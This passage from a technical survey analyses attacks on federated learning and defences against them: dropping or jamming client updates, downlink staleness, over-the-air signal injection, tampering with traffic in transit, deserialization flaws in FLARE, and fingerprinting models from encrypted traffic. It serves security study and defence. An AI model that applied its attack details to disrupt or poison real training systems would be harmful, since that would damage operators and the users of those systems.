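other client: (n − sλ) / (n(n − s))

With 60 clients, 15 of them identified, and a factor of 2, each identified client has a selection probability of 1/30 and each other client 1/90, compared with 1/60 for every client under uniform selection. The 15 identified clients fill about half of the places instead of a quarter.

If the server has identified all 15 holders of a class and the attacker blocks five of them, a round of ten clients includes about five holders, and about 3.3 of their updates arrive, making up 40 percent of the updates received. Without the defence, the share would be 18 percent under the same attack and 25 percent with no attack. The defended model therefore gets more training on the class, even under attack, than an undefended model that is not attacked.

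The results on DBPedia, the collection of encyclopedia texts, fit this calculation. The table gives accuracy on class 1 after 300 rounds, with five clients blocked and, in the combined attack, five poisoned. The server can read every update in the first two columns of results, but only the sum of the updates in the last.

| Attack and defence | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted, with secure aggregation |
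|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Dropping | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Dropping, UpSampling | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Both attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both attacks, clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both attacks, UpSampling | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Both attacks, UpSampling and clipping | 94% | 95% | 93% |

On this class, the encrypted results are nearly the same as the plaintext ones that the paper's introduction highlights.

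UpSampling alone fails against the combined attack because doubling how often the honest clients appear can't offset a tenfold increase in the size of the malicious updates. The server also needs clipping, which removes that increase. Clipping alone isn't enough because it doesn't restore the missing honest updates, and dropping alone had already reduced accuracy on this class to nearly zero.

The comparison with 87 percent slightly overstates how well the defence counters the attack, because UpSampling also helps when there is no attack and too few clients hold examples of a class, as Severi and colleagues note. A fairer baseline would be a model trained with UpSampling and no attack, but they don't report one. The 96 percent figure shows that the class is usable again, but not how much harm the attack still does.

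The defence did worse when the attacker blocked a larger share of the holders. On EMNIST, the attacker blocked two-thirds as many clients as there were holders. With nine holders and plaintext traffic, accuracy on the digit 1 fell from 92 to 25 percent, and UpSampling restored it only to 76 percent. If all six blocked clients are holders, three holders remain, and doubling their chances of selection gives them the weight of six. On DBPedia, ten of the 15 holders remained, and doubling gave them the weight of 20. Doubling can therefore make up for the loss of at most half the holders.

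Encryption changes this because the attacker then blocks many of the wrong clients. In the same EMNIST setting, UpSampling raised accuracy under dropping from 76 to 96 percent. The server could also use a larger factor, but with 15 of 60 clients identified, a factor of 4 would mean selecting only those 15.

### When the server sees only sums

Encryption gives the defender an advantage, since the server can decrypt each update and the attacker can't. Secure aggregation removes that advantage, because the server must then credit every participant with the result of the whole round, as the network attacker does.

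The next table gives accuracy on the target class under the combined attack, with UpSampling and clipping. Each figure is a simple average of all the reported settings, nine for EMNIST and three for each of the other datasets.

| Data | No attack or defence | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted, with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 78% | 38% | 76% | 64% |
| FashionMNIST | 76% | 80% | 85% | 82% |
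| DBPedia | 67% | 78% | 83% | 80% |

With the defence in place, secure aggregation lowers accuracy by about 12 points on EMNIST, where useful clients are hard to identify from sums, and by only three or four on the other datasets. For the digit 1 with 15 holders, accuracy was 94 percent when the server could read the updates and 84 percent when it couldn't, though the attacker had the same information in both cases. Small differences deserve caution because two sets of four runs can differ by ten points through chance alone. In the DBPedia table, dropping gave 22 percent in one column and 32 in the next, with an equally informed attacker and no defence in both.

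The results with clipping also assume that something, such as RoFL's proofs, enforces the limit on updates the server can't read.

Other methods could give the server more information about clients. *FedGT* (2023) reveals the summed updates of overlapping groups of clients, so the server can use the pattern of good and bad groups to identify malicious clients. The same pattern might reveal useful clients, with some loss of privacy.

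In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) keep the updates fully hidden and let the clients compute the scores. Each client knows its own update, so it can subtract that update from the new global model and test what remains. A client can exaggerate when reporting its own value, so in their Everybody-Else score the other clients do the evaluation. With five hospitals, A to E, A's score comes partly from four tests, in which B, C, D and E each remove their own update. A's update is present in all four tests and each of the others in only three, so the average reflects A's contribution more than anyone else's.

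In principle, the hospitals could run these tests on a single disease, but they would all need the test data. The method also assumes that every organisation takes part in each round and trains honestly. It was designed to divide rewards fairly among selfish participants, which is an easier problem than resisting sabotage.

### Choosing what to protect, and whom to trust

UpSampling requires the server to know which population is under attack and to have examples of its data. A keyboard operator could collect public text in Welsh, but for a rare disease, the only examples may be in the hospitals whose updates the attacker is dropping. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found it impractical to assume the server has even a small clean validation set.

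The server can't protect every group this way, because the probabilities must add up to one. In the 60-client example, doubling the chances of 15 clients cuts those of the other 45 by a third. If the operator guesses that the attacker wants to suppress Welsh and the real target is Breton, the defence will make the attack more damaging unless the same clients write in both languages. An operator could test the model separately on many groups and favour whichever one falls behind, but this wouldn't help a group missing from the tests.

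Attackers can also exploit a server that favours some clients. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to make the server choose them. The poisoned clients in the UpSampling experiments were poor candidates for this, since false labels raise the loss on the target class. A patient attacker could instead train honestly on real Welsh text, wait for the server to favour the client, and then begin to poison. If the client earned a credit of +0.4 in each of ten rounds and then −0.5 in the next, its average would still be about 0.32. Clipping would limit the harm per round, but the client would take part twice as often.

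In the ACE attack, a client can look useful without doing any useful training. It predicts the next global model from the previous ones and sends something close to the prediction. The attack worked against all five scoring methods that Xu and colleagues tested, and six countermeasures failed to stop it. Those methods differ from UpSampling's score, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. Still, a client that copied the expected global model would share in the average improvement on Welsh. It would probably rank below the clients with real Welsh text and above those with none.

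An attacker could also try to lower an honest client's score. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, did this in simulations with five clients. The attacker needed only 1 to 3 percent of the server's validation data, but it had to see the honest updates before sending its own, which encryption should normally prevent. Raising the attacker's own score required the full validation set and tended to improve the model, because lower loss raised the score. Against UpSampling, lowering rivals' scores looks like the greater danger, because it could make the server neglect the clients it should favour.

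*Oort* (2020), a system that selects clients by their estimated usefulness, has safeguards against such manipulation. It caps each client's usefulness score, draws at random among high-scoring clients, and stops selecting a client after a set number of rounds. The cap and the random draws would suit UpSampling, but the limit on rounds would hinder it when few clients hold data from a class, because the server has to select those clients repeatedly.

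Later defences have mostly dealt with malicious clients. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the work on network adversaries, combines clustering of updates, tracking of clients' activity and distillation, which trains a clean model on another model's outputs. It targets stealthy backdoors and, despite its name, isn't designed for dropped traffic. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) ranks updates by their loss on trusted server data and averages only those with the lowest loss. Like UpSampling, it needs representative data. If the server's data contained no Welsh, the ranking would not reflect how much an update improved the model's performance in Welsh.

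No one appears to have independently replicated UpSampling as of late 2026, so the evidence for it is still one set of simulations with 60 to 100 clients.

### Other routes and more servers

Unlike UpSampling, remedies in the network don't require anyone to guess the attacker's target. Severi and colleagues mention three: monitoring the network for faulty paths, securing the routing protocols, and sending traffic through a resilient overlay, a network of relays that can route around problems. They consider these generally ineffective against stealthy dropping. Clients could also send each update over two separate routes, so that an attacker would have to block both, but this doubles the traffic and doesn't help if both routes begin with the same hostile provider.

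Redundant servers extend the idea to the receiving end. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a server whose aggregation program runs in a secure enclave on a machine that an attacker controls. The attacker can't read or change the updates but can discard them before they reach the enclave. The attacker can also return the enclave to an earlier saved state and rerun client selection until a convenient group comes up. Wu and colleagues say that Google's enclave design uses a ledger to guard against such rollbacks but doesn't prevent the host from discarding updates.

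In their test on CIFAR-10, the attacker excluded clients that held pictures of trucks, and the model recognised only 12.5 percent of trucks. With DIST-FL, it recognised 84.0 percent. The experiment doesn't test UpSampling, but it independently confirms that excluding clients that hold one class can ruin the model's performance on that class.

DIST-FL uses 2f + 1 servers, of which up to f may be malicious. One server leads each round and sends the others a list of the updates it has received. They reply with any that are missing, and the leader can't combine the updates until f + 1 servers, itself included, have confirmed the list. With three servers, for example, two must confirm, so at least one of those two is honest. Training converged in about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 for a single server.

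This protects an update only if it reaches an honest server. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't dominate the whole network and that honest clients and servers can exchange messages within seconds or minutes. An internet provider that blocks a customer's traffic to all the servers violates that assumption. UpSampling doesn't solve this, because a fully blocked client can't send updates even if it is selected twice as often. Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting more clients from the affected population, which would help if some of them use a different provider.

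## Jamming the radio link between clients and server

On a wireless network, an attacker within radio range can cut off a client without controlling a router or an internet provider. The attacker uses a jammer, a transmitter that sends noise on the frequency a receiver is tuned to, so that the receiver can't make out the genuine signal.

In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulated such an attacker in a small network. Ten radio sensors at different locations train a model together to tell two types of signal apart. Without jamming, the model is 94.4 percent accurate after 100 rounds. The attacker's budget is the number of clients it can jam in each round.

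### Blocking uploads and blocking downloads

In an uplink attack, the jammer stops a client's update from reaching the server. This has the same effect as dropping the update on a wired network, and the server averages the other updates that arrive.

In a downlink attack, the jammer stops the new global model from reaching a client. The client keeps training an old model, and the server still includes its updates in the average. The client is honest, but its updates correct errors that the global model may no longer make.

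Suppose the model is a single number, its best value is 5.0 for all ten clients, and local training moves a client's copy halfway to that value. The clients start at 2.0 and each sends +1.5, which takes the global model to 3.5. From then on, the attacker blocks one client's downloads. If that client restarts every round from 2.0, the last model it received, it keeps sending +1.5. The global model rises past 5.0 and settles at about 5.33, where the other nine clients' updates of −0.17 each cancel the outdated +1.5. Blocking this client's uploads instead would have done no harm, because the other nine agree on 5.0.

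The downlink attack was also the more damaging one in the experiment, as the results for a budget of one client show.

| Jamming | Accuracy after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4% |
| Uploads of client 8 | 84.8% |
| Downloads of client 3 | 63.1% |
| Downloads of a changing victim | 93.5% |

If the two signal types are equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so blocking one client's downloads removed most of what the model had learned.

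The best targets for the uplink attack are clients with poor local models, such as client 8, while the best targets for the downlink attack are clients with good ones, such as client 3. A client with a poor local model may have unusual data, perhaps from a sensor with bad reception. If so, the global model can't learn from the other nine clients what it would have learned from that client's updates. A client that learns well from its own data probably sends large updates, and in the single-number example, the error from an outdated update grows with the update's size. These explanations are plausible, but ten clients are too few to separate the effect of local model quality from the effects of other differences between sensors.

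The effect of jamming depends heavily on which clients are jammed. Blocking some clients' downloads changed the accuracy little or even raised it. An attacker can't normally measure the accuracy of the clients' local models, so Shi and Sagduyu also consider an attacker who ranks the clients by observing the radio spectrum.

### Why the same victim should stay blocked

The paper contradicts itself on whether the attacker should keep the same victim. Its table of downlink results gives 63.1 percent accuracy when the victim is fixed and 93.5 percent when it changes. The introduction swaps the two labels and gives 93.6 instead of 93.5. The table is almost certainly right, because its figure for a fixed victim matches the separate result for client 3.

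The way the attack works also suggests that the table is correct. A client needs only one successful download to catch up with the others. If the attacker picks one of ten clients at random each round, a given client has a 1 in 100 chance of missing two particular consecutive downloads. Its model is therefore rarely more than one round old, whereas a fixed victim's model falls further behind every round.

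For the same reason, unreliable jamming should weaken a downlink attack more than an uplink attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. A run of missed downloads then has an average length of 1/(1 − p), which is ten if p = 0.9 but only two if p = 0.5. In an uplink attack, the number of lost updates falls only in proportion to p, from 90 to 50 in 100 rounds. Shi and Sagduyu extend their attack to jamming that sometimes fails and to clients that work at different speeds. Slow clients can let an attacker block more of them with the same jamming capacity. If two clients each need two rounds to train and they report in alternate rounds, an attacker who can jam only one client at a time can block every upload from both.

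A server could prevent most of the downlink damage by numbering its global models and rejecting updates that start from an old one. Jamming a client's downlink would then do no more harm than blocking its uploads. In this experiment, the most damaging uplink attack on a single client left accuracy at 84.8 percent, far above the 63.1 percent under the downlink attack. The check would also exclude honest but slow clients, so it suits a system in which every client normally finishes each round.

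### How far the result carries

The experiment is small. The network has 14,626 parameters, about a hundredth the size of Google's early next-word model, and it chooses between only two classes. Each client contributes a tenth of the average, far more than a phone does in Gboard, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about systems that large. They are more relevant to sensors on a farm or in a factory, where clients are few, stay in one place and may all share one base station.

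Research on jamming has begun to cover larger models, although the settings differ. *R-SFLLM* (2024), for example, studies jamming in split federated learning of language models, where the client and server each run part of the network and exchange intermediate results.

An experiment with more participants suggests that jamming a tenth of them can have little effect on accuracy. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues, including Sagduyu (2025), simulated 100 vehicles that exchange models directly with their neighbours to detect malicious safety messages. Jamming the ten vehicles with the most accurate models lowered average accuracy only from 80.0 to 79.8 percent, and jamming the best 50 lowered it to 74.1 percent. When every vehicle was jammed and so trained alone, average accuracy was 68.1 percent. The paper describes jammed vehicles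 both as losing their incoming connections and as unable to pass on their models, so it is unclear whether blocked reception or blocked transmission caused the loss of accuracy.

The same experiment combined jamming with flipped labels. When 47 vehicles each flipped half of their labels, accuracy was 73.1 percent, and jamming 25 vehicles as well lowered it to 60.0 percent. But jamming sometimes helped the defenders. With 70 vehicles flipping all their labels, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 56.2 percent when the attacker also jammed 47 vehicles. Demir and colleagues explain that jamming can cut off vehicles whose misleading models would otherwise spread. An attacker who uses both methods therefore has to avoid jamming its own poisoned clients.

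### Servers that wait and servers that go on

The effect of jamming also depends on how the server handles a missing update. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) used radio signals to identify the type of model that clients were training, then jammed the uploads of chosen clients. Their 5G test network had three clients.

In the synchronous version, the server waited for every selected client, so jamming one delayed the whole round, as the average times show.

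| Model | Normal round | Jammed round | Increase in total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (often used for images) | 44 s | 243 s | 152% |
| Recurrent (used for sequences) | 26 s | 195 s | 157% |

These figures imply that the attacker jammed about a third of the rounds for the convolutional model and a quarter for the recurrent one. Final accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of training without jamming, because the delayed updates eventually arrived. A server with a deadline would have finished sooner but lost the delayed updates, as in the attack on client 8.

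In asynchronous training, the server changes the global model whenever an update arrives. Jamming delays updates, so the global model may have changed since the client computed them. Jamming uploads can therefore produce outdated updates, as jamming the downlink does. When Shuvo and colleagues briefly jammed the client training the recurrent model, the test loss continued to rise for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped. It later fell almost to its normal level, and final accuracy was 62.6 percent, compared with 62.8 percent without jamming. Continuous jamming of the convolutional client did more lasting damage, raising the loss by 6.66.

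An operator who monitored only the time per round would notice the synchronous attack at once but could miss the asynchronous one. There were only three clients, so each had far more influence on the model than it would in a large federation.

### Adding updates in the air

In ordinary digital radio, jamming can destroy a message but can't easily change it into another valid one, because the receiver checks each packet for errors and discards damaged ones. Over-the-air computation removes this protection. All clients transmit at the same time on the same frequency, with the strength of each signal representing a number. The radio waves add together, so the server receives only the sum of the updates.

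The method saves time. In an example from *Waveforms for Computing Over the Air* (Perez-Neira, Martinez-Gost and colleagues, 2024), 100 one-second signals take one second to send instead of 100. But the method needs precise timing and a shared receiver, and most radio systems in use are built to separate packets, as Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang point out in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025). They consider it most natural within a single cell, a factory floor or a similar area. The attacks below are therefore mainly a concern for future systems.

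Anyone who transmits on the right frequency at the right time adds a number to the sum. Nordlund, Chen and Larsson (2023), in *Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples*, write the average that the server calculates as

(1/K) · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) + (h/η) · b + z/η

Here K is the number of clients, sₖ is client k's number, b is the attacker's signal, h describes how that signal changes on its way to the server, and z is noise. The scale factor η is the same for all clients. Each client adjusts its transmission for its own reception, so that all the numbers arrive on the same scale. Since no client may exceed the maximum power P, the largest possible scale is

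η = √P · minₖ (K|hₖ| / |sₖ|)

where hₖ describes client k's path to the server. The client that finds it hardest to be heard sets the scale for everyone, and a low scale makes the attacker's signal count for more.

In the keyboard example, clients A, B and C have updates of +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3, which average 0.2. If the maximum power is 1 and all three have perfect reception (hₖ = 1), then η = 5. An attacker with equally good reception who transmits b = 1 adds 0.2 to the average, so the server calculates 0.4. If C's reception falls to 0.1, η falls to 1, so the same attack adds 1.0 and the server calculates 1.2.

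By interfering with the radio link, an outsider can attack training as a malicious client could, without joining the system. Neither attestation nor an identity check would stop it. Random noise is enough to disrupt training, but planting a backdoor would be much harder, because the attacker would have to match the clients' timing and know how its own signal changes on the way to the server.

The formula may also explain why large systems are safer. If the weakest client's reception stays the same, η grows in proportion to K, and the attacker's share of the average shrinks. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) likewise found in experiments that adding clients made training more resilient to malicious attacks. In practice, more clients will usually include some with worse reception, and many designs therefore leave out clients whose reception is below a threshold. However, Perez-Neira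 and colleagues note that the method withstands jamming only if the jammer is weaker than the combined signal.

### Detecting an outsider's signal

As with secure aggregation, the server has only a sum, so it can't apply the median or Krum directly.

Nordlund and colleagues propose adding dummy zeros to the clients' data. The clients use a shared secret to mix the zeros with the real numbers before sending them, and the server reverses the mixing. Without an attack, the dummy positions then contain only noise. An attacker who doesn't know the secret can't avoid those positions.

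With one real number and one dummy, the mixing can be a rotation. Suppose the clients' average is (0.2, 0) and the secret rotation is 30 degrees, so the server should receive about (0.17, 0.10). The attacker adds 1 to the first number only. The server reverses the rotation and gets about (1.07, −0.50). The second number is the dummy and should be zero, so its nonzero value exposes the attack.

In simulations with 100 clients within 100 metres of the server, this secret mixing detected attacks better than independent random dummies when few dummies were used. However, the method only detects attacks and can't recover the true average, so an attacker who keeps transmitting could still force the server to discard every round. A malicious client would also know the secret and could give it to an outsider.

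Another defence is to have the clients transmit in separate groups, as in grouped secure aggregation. In *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) add a reputation score for each device and try to put suspected attackers in the same group. With 40 devices, six of them malicious, this improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.9 to 7.1 percent over random grouping. The method worked best with two groups, compared with five for random grouping, so it also used less radio time.

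All the attackers in that test were registered devices. An outsider has no reputation score for the server to lower and could transmit during any group's turn. The server would then receive a bad sum and might lower the scores of the honest devices in that group. By choosing when to transmit, the attacker could make the defence penalise a particular set of clients.

*Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (2025) describes a method that assigns a separate frequency to each possible value. The server can estimate from the signal strength on each frequency how many devices sent that value, though not which ones. If 47 devices send values near zero and three send a very large one, the server can see the outliers and could take a median. The method was designed to handle malicious devices, but an outsider's signal would appear in the same distribution. It uses more radio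 capacity, because every parameter of the model needs its own set of frequencies or time slots.

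## Reading and altering traffic between clients and server

A jammer or a hostile router can keep an update from reaching the server. If the connection is unprotected, an attacker on the route can also read or replace the update. Replacing it amounts to model poisoning, even though the client is honest and its device has not been compromised.

In the keyboard example, a router that changed C's honest +0.3 to +6.0 would do as much damage as a malicious C. Attestation would not help, because the phone and the app are genuine. The attacker doesn't have to infect any phones, and the number of updates they can falsify depends on how many connections cross the router. A provider that carries a fifth of a federation's traffic could falsify a fifth of its updates, about the share that most attacks on robust aggregation needed.

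*Securing Federated Learning* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes a man-in-the-middle attacker, who poses as the server to the clients and as a client to the server. Besides altering the clients' updates, this attacker can replace the global model on its way to the clients. A client could then receive a model designed to leak its data, as it could from a malicious server, and the attacker could read the update the client sends back. The server can at least apply the median or Krum to altered updates, because it receives the false values.

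### What TLS stops

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most websites, prevents others from reading or altering traffic. When a client connects, the server presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular name. The server proves it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on new secret keys that nobody on the route can work out.

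They then divide the data into records and protect each one with authenticated encryption. The sender encrypts the record and attaches a tag, a short code computed from the encrypted data, the secret key and the record's number. The receiver recomputes the tag. If somebody has changed a single bit, or sent record 7 a second time in place of record 8, the tags don't match and the receiver closes the connection. An attacker who tampers with an update can therefore only stop it from arriving.

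As Severi and colleagues' attack shows, TLS can't stop anyone from dropping or delaying packets, and it doesn't hide which addresses are communicating, when, or how much they send.

If updates are not encrypted, an eavesdropper who captures one could recover training data from it or copy the client's model. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) compares clients that send their whole trained model with clients that send only the difference from the global model. An eavesdropper who captures only the difference also needs the global model to reconstruct the client's model, but an attacker who has joined as a client already has the global model.

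Ordinary TLS checks only the server's identity, so the server needs some other way to recognise its clients. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate. P2PFL's *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*, a guide to a framework for training without a central server, recommends mutual TLS to protect against impersonation. However, a certificate doesn't show that its holder is honest. Gilbert points out that public-key cryptography can deliver a message securely to the intended recipient but can't guarantee that the recipient is trustworthy.

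### Certificates, settings and software flaws

TLS fails if an attacker obtains a certificate that clients accept as the server's. Certificate authorities often check applicants by asking them to put a certain file on their website, so an attacker who hijacks the route to that website might pass the check. The attacker could then hold one encrypted connection with the client and another with the server, and read or alter everything that passes between them.

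A federation can avoid relying on public certificate authorities by running its own. Open Federated Learning's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* describes a framework that uses TLS by default and supplies scripts to create a private authority. Security then depends on guarding the authority's private key and delivering its certificate safely to every participant. Anyone who copied the key could issue certificates for a fake server or nonexistent hospitals.

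Other software leaves encryption to the operator. The basic deployment guide for Flower, which Mwanje and colleagues used in their tests, starts the server and clients with the "--insecure" option. Flower's *Enable TLS connections* explains how to replace this option with certificates, and treats client authentication as a separate step. Some internal connections between Flower's programs also remain unencrypted unless the operator configures them, and Flower advises keeping these connections inside a trusted network. Flower's *Enable TLS for Secure Connections* strongly recommends encryption in production, so the main danger is that an operator puts a trial set-up into service unchanged.

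NVIDIA's FLARE framework has stricter defaults. According to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, it uses mutual TLS unless the operator chooses TLS without client certificates or no encryption. The unencrypted option is meant for a server behind a secure proxy, an intermediate machine that accepts the clients' encrypted connections. Such a proxy can read and alter every update. Since version 2.5, each message has also carried a token and a signature, but the server issues both when the client logs in, before any training, so they identify the client but can't show whether somebody has changed an update.

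Encryption also doesn't fix flaws in the programs that process the messages. A receiver has to convert incoming bytes into objects its program can use, a step called deserialization. Python's standard tool for this, pickle, can run code hidden in the bytes. GitLab's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) reports that pickle could let an attacker on the network without an account run code on machines with NVIDIA FLARE versions before 2.1.4. GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) describes a similar flaw in the part of the software that transported the certificate authority's credentials.

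NVIDIA replaced pickle with its own format, FOBS, which accepts only registered object types. In April 2026 it disclosed that a malicious FOBS message might also lead to code execution. The attack requires some access rights, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA FLARE SDK FOBS Deserialization CVE-2026-24186* (2026). NVIDIA disclosed a worse flaw, in the web dashboard, on the same day. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker without an account could bypass the access controls and possibly tamper with data or run code. Version 2.7.2 fixed both flaws and a third, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's notice. An intruder who can run code on the server can change the average directly, without altering updates in transit.

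The federated learning framework Flower shares its name with an unrelated tool that monitors the Celery task queue, which makes the framework's vulnerabilities harder to search for. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flower package* (2022) lists a login bypass in the Celery tool.

### Adding to an encrypted update

TLS protects an update only as far as the server, which then decrypts it. With homomorphic encryption, the server can add updates without decrypting them. If three clients encrypt 4, 7 and 1, the server combines the ciphertexts into an encryption of 12, which only someone with the secret key can read.

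Additively homomorphic encryption hides the updates from both the server and an eavesdropper, but it doesn't prove that a ciphertext is unaltered. Clients encrypt with a public key, which an attacker may also have. If client A sends an encryption of 4, the attacker could replace it with an encryption of 100. The attacker could also add ciphertexts together, as the server does. Adding an encryption of 100 to A's ciphertext produces a valid encryption of 104, and adding A's ciphertext to itself produces an encryption of 8. An attacker can therefore shift or scale an update without being able to read it.

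Clients can sign their ciphertexts or send them over TLS so that the server can detect changes made in transit. Neither measure stops a malicious client from encrypting a false update of its own, an attack that *BlindFL* (2025) includes in its threat model.

### A test with driver monitoring

*SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) combines partial homomorphic encryption with a check for altered updates. Its model recognises ten kinds of driver behaviour, such as texting or drinking, in photographs from a collection of over 50,000. Six clients, each with pictures of three to five drivers, trained the model for 120 rounds. All six ran on one computer, so the network attack was simulated.

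Each client clips its gradients and adds noise for differential privacy. It then encrypts only those entries of its update that are at least as large as

τ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε₀

where C is the clipping limit, and δ and ε₀ set the strength of the privacy protection. With C = 1.2, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε₀ = 4, τ is about 1.45, the same as the standard deviation of the noise. The client sends all smaller entries unencrypted, along with a list of which entries are which.

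How much of the update is encrypted depends on the learning rate, because the client multiplies the noisy gradient by that rate before comparing the result with τ. At a learning rate of 1, the noise alone would push about a third of the entries over the threshold. At 0.01, it would push almost none over, so an attacker could read and alter nearly the whole update.

Gül and colleagues recognise that an attacker can encrypt a false update with the public key and substitute it for a genuine one. After each round, the server therefore measures the new model's loss L on a set of clean examples. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the loss in the rounds so far, the server rejects the round when

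|L − μ| > 3s

and goes back to the previous model. Suppose μ is 0.50 and s is 0.02. The server then accepts any loss between 0.44 and 0.56. An attack that raised the loss on one of ten equally common classes by 0.5 would raise the average by only 0.05 and pass. When the check does catch an attack, the server discards the work of all six clients, so an attacker who triggered it every round would stop the training.

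It is also unclear how the server could run the check. In the published algorithm, only the clients can decrypt the combined update, but the server needs the decrypted model to measure its loss. A client could supply the model, but the server would then have to trust that client.

The table gives the final accuracy for some of the methods that Gül and colleagues compared. In the last column, two of the six clients were malicious. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 percent.

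| Method | No attack | Updates altered in transit | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Clipping and noise only | 80.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% |
| Partial encryption only | 95.8% | 95.0% | 14.0% |
| Full encryption only | 95.8% | 94.8% | 13.8% |
| SecureDrive-FL | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Trimmed mean, no encryption | 94.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| Krum, no encryption | 84.4% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

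Encryption appears to have protected the model from alteration, but a forged ciphertext should have done as much damage as a forged plaintext. Either the loss check caught the forgeries or the simulated attack made little use of them, and the results don't show which. The trimmed mean and Krum beat SecureDrive-FL under both attacks, although neither keeps updates secret. The false updates were probably easy to recognise as outliers.

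The comparison also lacks the most obvious alternative, plain averaging over TLS, which would have prevented the alteration without lowering accuracy and probably without adding much time. SecureDrive-FL took 9,588 seconds without an attack, about 25 times as long as plain averaging. The 8 to 10 percent overhead reported in the abstract is relative to training with clipping and noise, which accounts for most of the time. Encrypting only part of each update took 1,254 seconds, compared with 1,238 for full encryption, so it saved no time.

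### Recognising a model from its traffic

An observer can learn something even from properly encrypted traffic. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove a lower limit on how much. Suppose an application does one of two things, and some measure of its traffic, such as average packet size, differs between them by Δ. Under certain conditions, the observer gains at least

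(1 / (2 ln 2)) · (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

bits of information about which one it is doing. C is the amount by which transmission distorts the traffic, L is the sensitivity of the measure to distortion, and ρ is the share of the difference that the observer can still detect. The result applies only if Δ is greater than 2LC. Despite the title, a system could avoid the leak by making its traffic uniform, but that costs bandwidth or time.

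Traffic follows the same pattern in each round: a download, a gap with almost no traffic while the client trains, and an upload. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 2 million parameters produces an upload of about 8 megabytes. The length of the gap depends partly on how much computation the model needs.

*FLARE*, an attack unrelated to NVIDIA's framework, uses this pattern to tell convolutional models from recurrent ones over Wi-Fi. The attacker listens at the access point and records the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets for about five minutes. One classifier uses statistics of the whole period, such as packets per second and the spread of packet sizes, while a second uses the distribution of packet lengths and details of the first and last packets. Both are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and a third model combines their results.

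In FLINT, Shuvo and colleagues carried out a similar attack over 5G, where an outsider can't see separate packets. But the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that state which device may transmit or receive, when, and how much. Anyone nearby with a suitable radio receiver can decode them. Each device appears under a temporary identifier that changes when it reconnects, so the attacker uses timing to work out which identifiers belong to the same device. In one recording of about ten minutes, the method correctly matched all eight identifiers to three devices.

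FLINT also fills in scheduling messages that the receiver has probably missed. It then analyses five minutes of traffic for how activity is spread over short and long time scales, how regular the rounds are, and how each round differs from the one before. Two sets of decision trees and a recurrent network make separate predictions, and logistic regression combines them.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

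| Test | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLARE*, familiar models | 0.99 | 0.98 | not tested |
| *FLARE*, unfamiliar models included | 0.91 | 0.88 | not tested |
| FLINT, familiar models | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Both experiments had only three clients. For Wi-Fi, the researchers also assumed that devices kept the same hardware address, but many phones now change theirs regularly. They mostly trained convolutional models on images and recurrent models on sequences such as motion-sensor readings, so the classifier may have partly detected the task or the model's size.

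Unfamiliar traffic is a greater problem for FLINT. When Shuvo and colleagues tested it on other traffic and set it to reject low-confidence classifications, it rejected only 11.1 percent and labelled the rest as one of the three model types. If a cell had 1,000 phones, with ten training a model and the other 990 producing traffic like that in the test, FLINT would wrongly label about 880 of the 990. An attacker would therefore first need another way to find the phones that are training.

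### What the knowledge is worth

An attacker who knows the type of model can guess what kind of data a client holds and better choose methods for recovering data or fooling the finished model. But every client in ordinary federated averaging receives the model, so fingerprinting is useful mainly to outsiders who can't join the training.

It can also help an attacker with limited means disrupt training. In the Wi-Fi experiment, the attacker took away two-thirds of the bandwidth the identified model needed.

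| Model | One client slowed, server waits | Several clients slowed, server doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, correctly identified | 109% longer | 319% longer |
| Convolutional, mistaken for recurrent | 0.1% longer | 40% longer |
| Recurrent, correctly identified | 20% longer | 19% longer |

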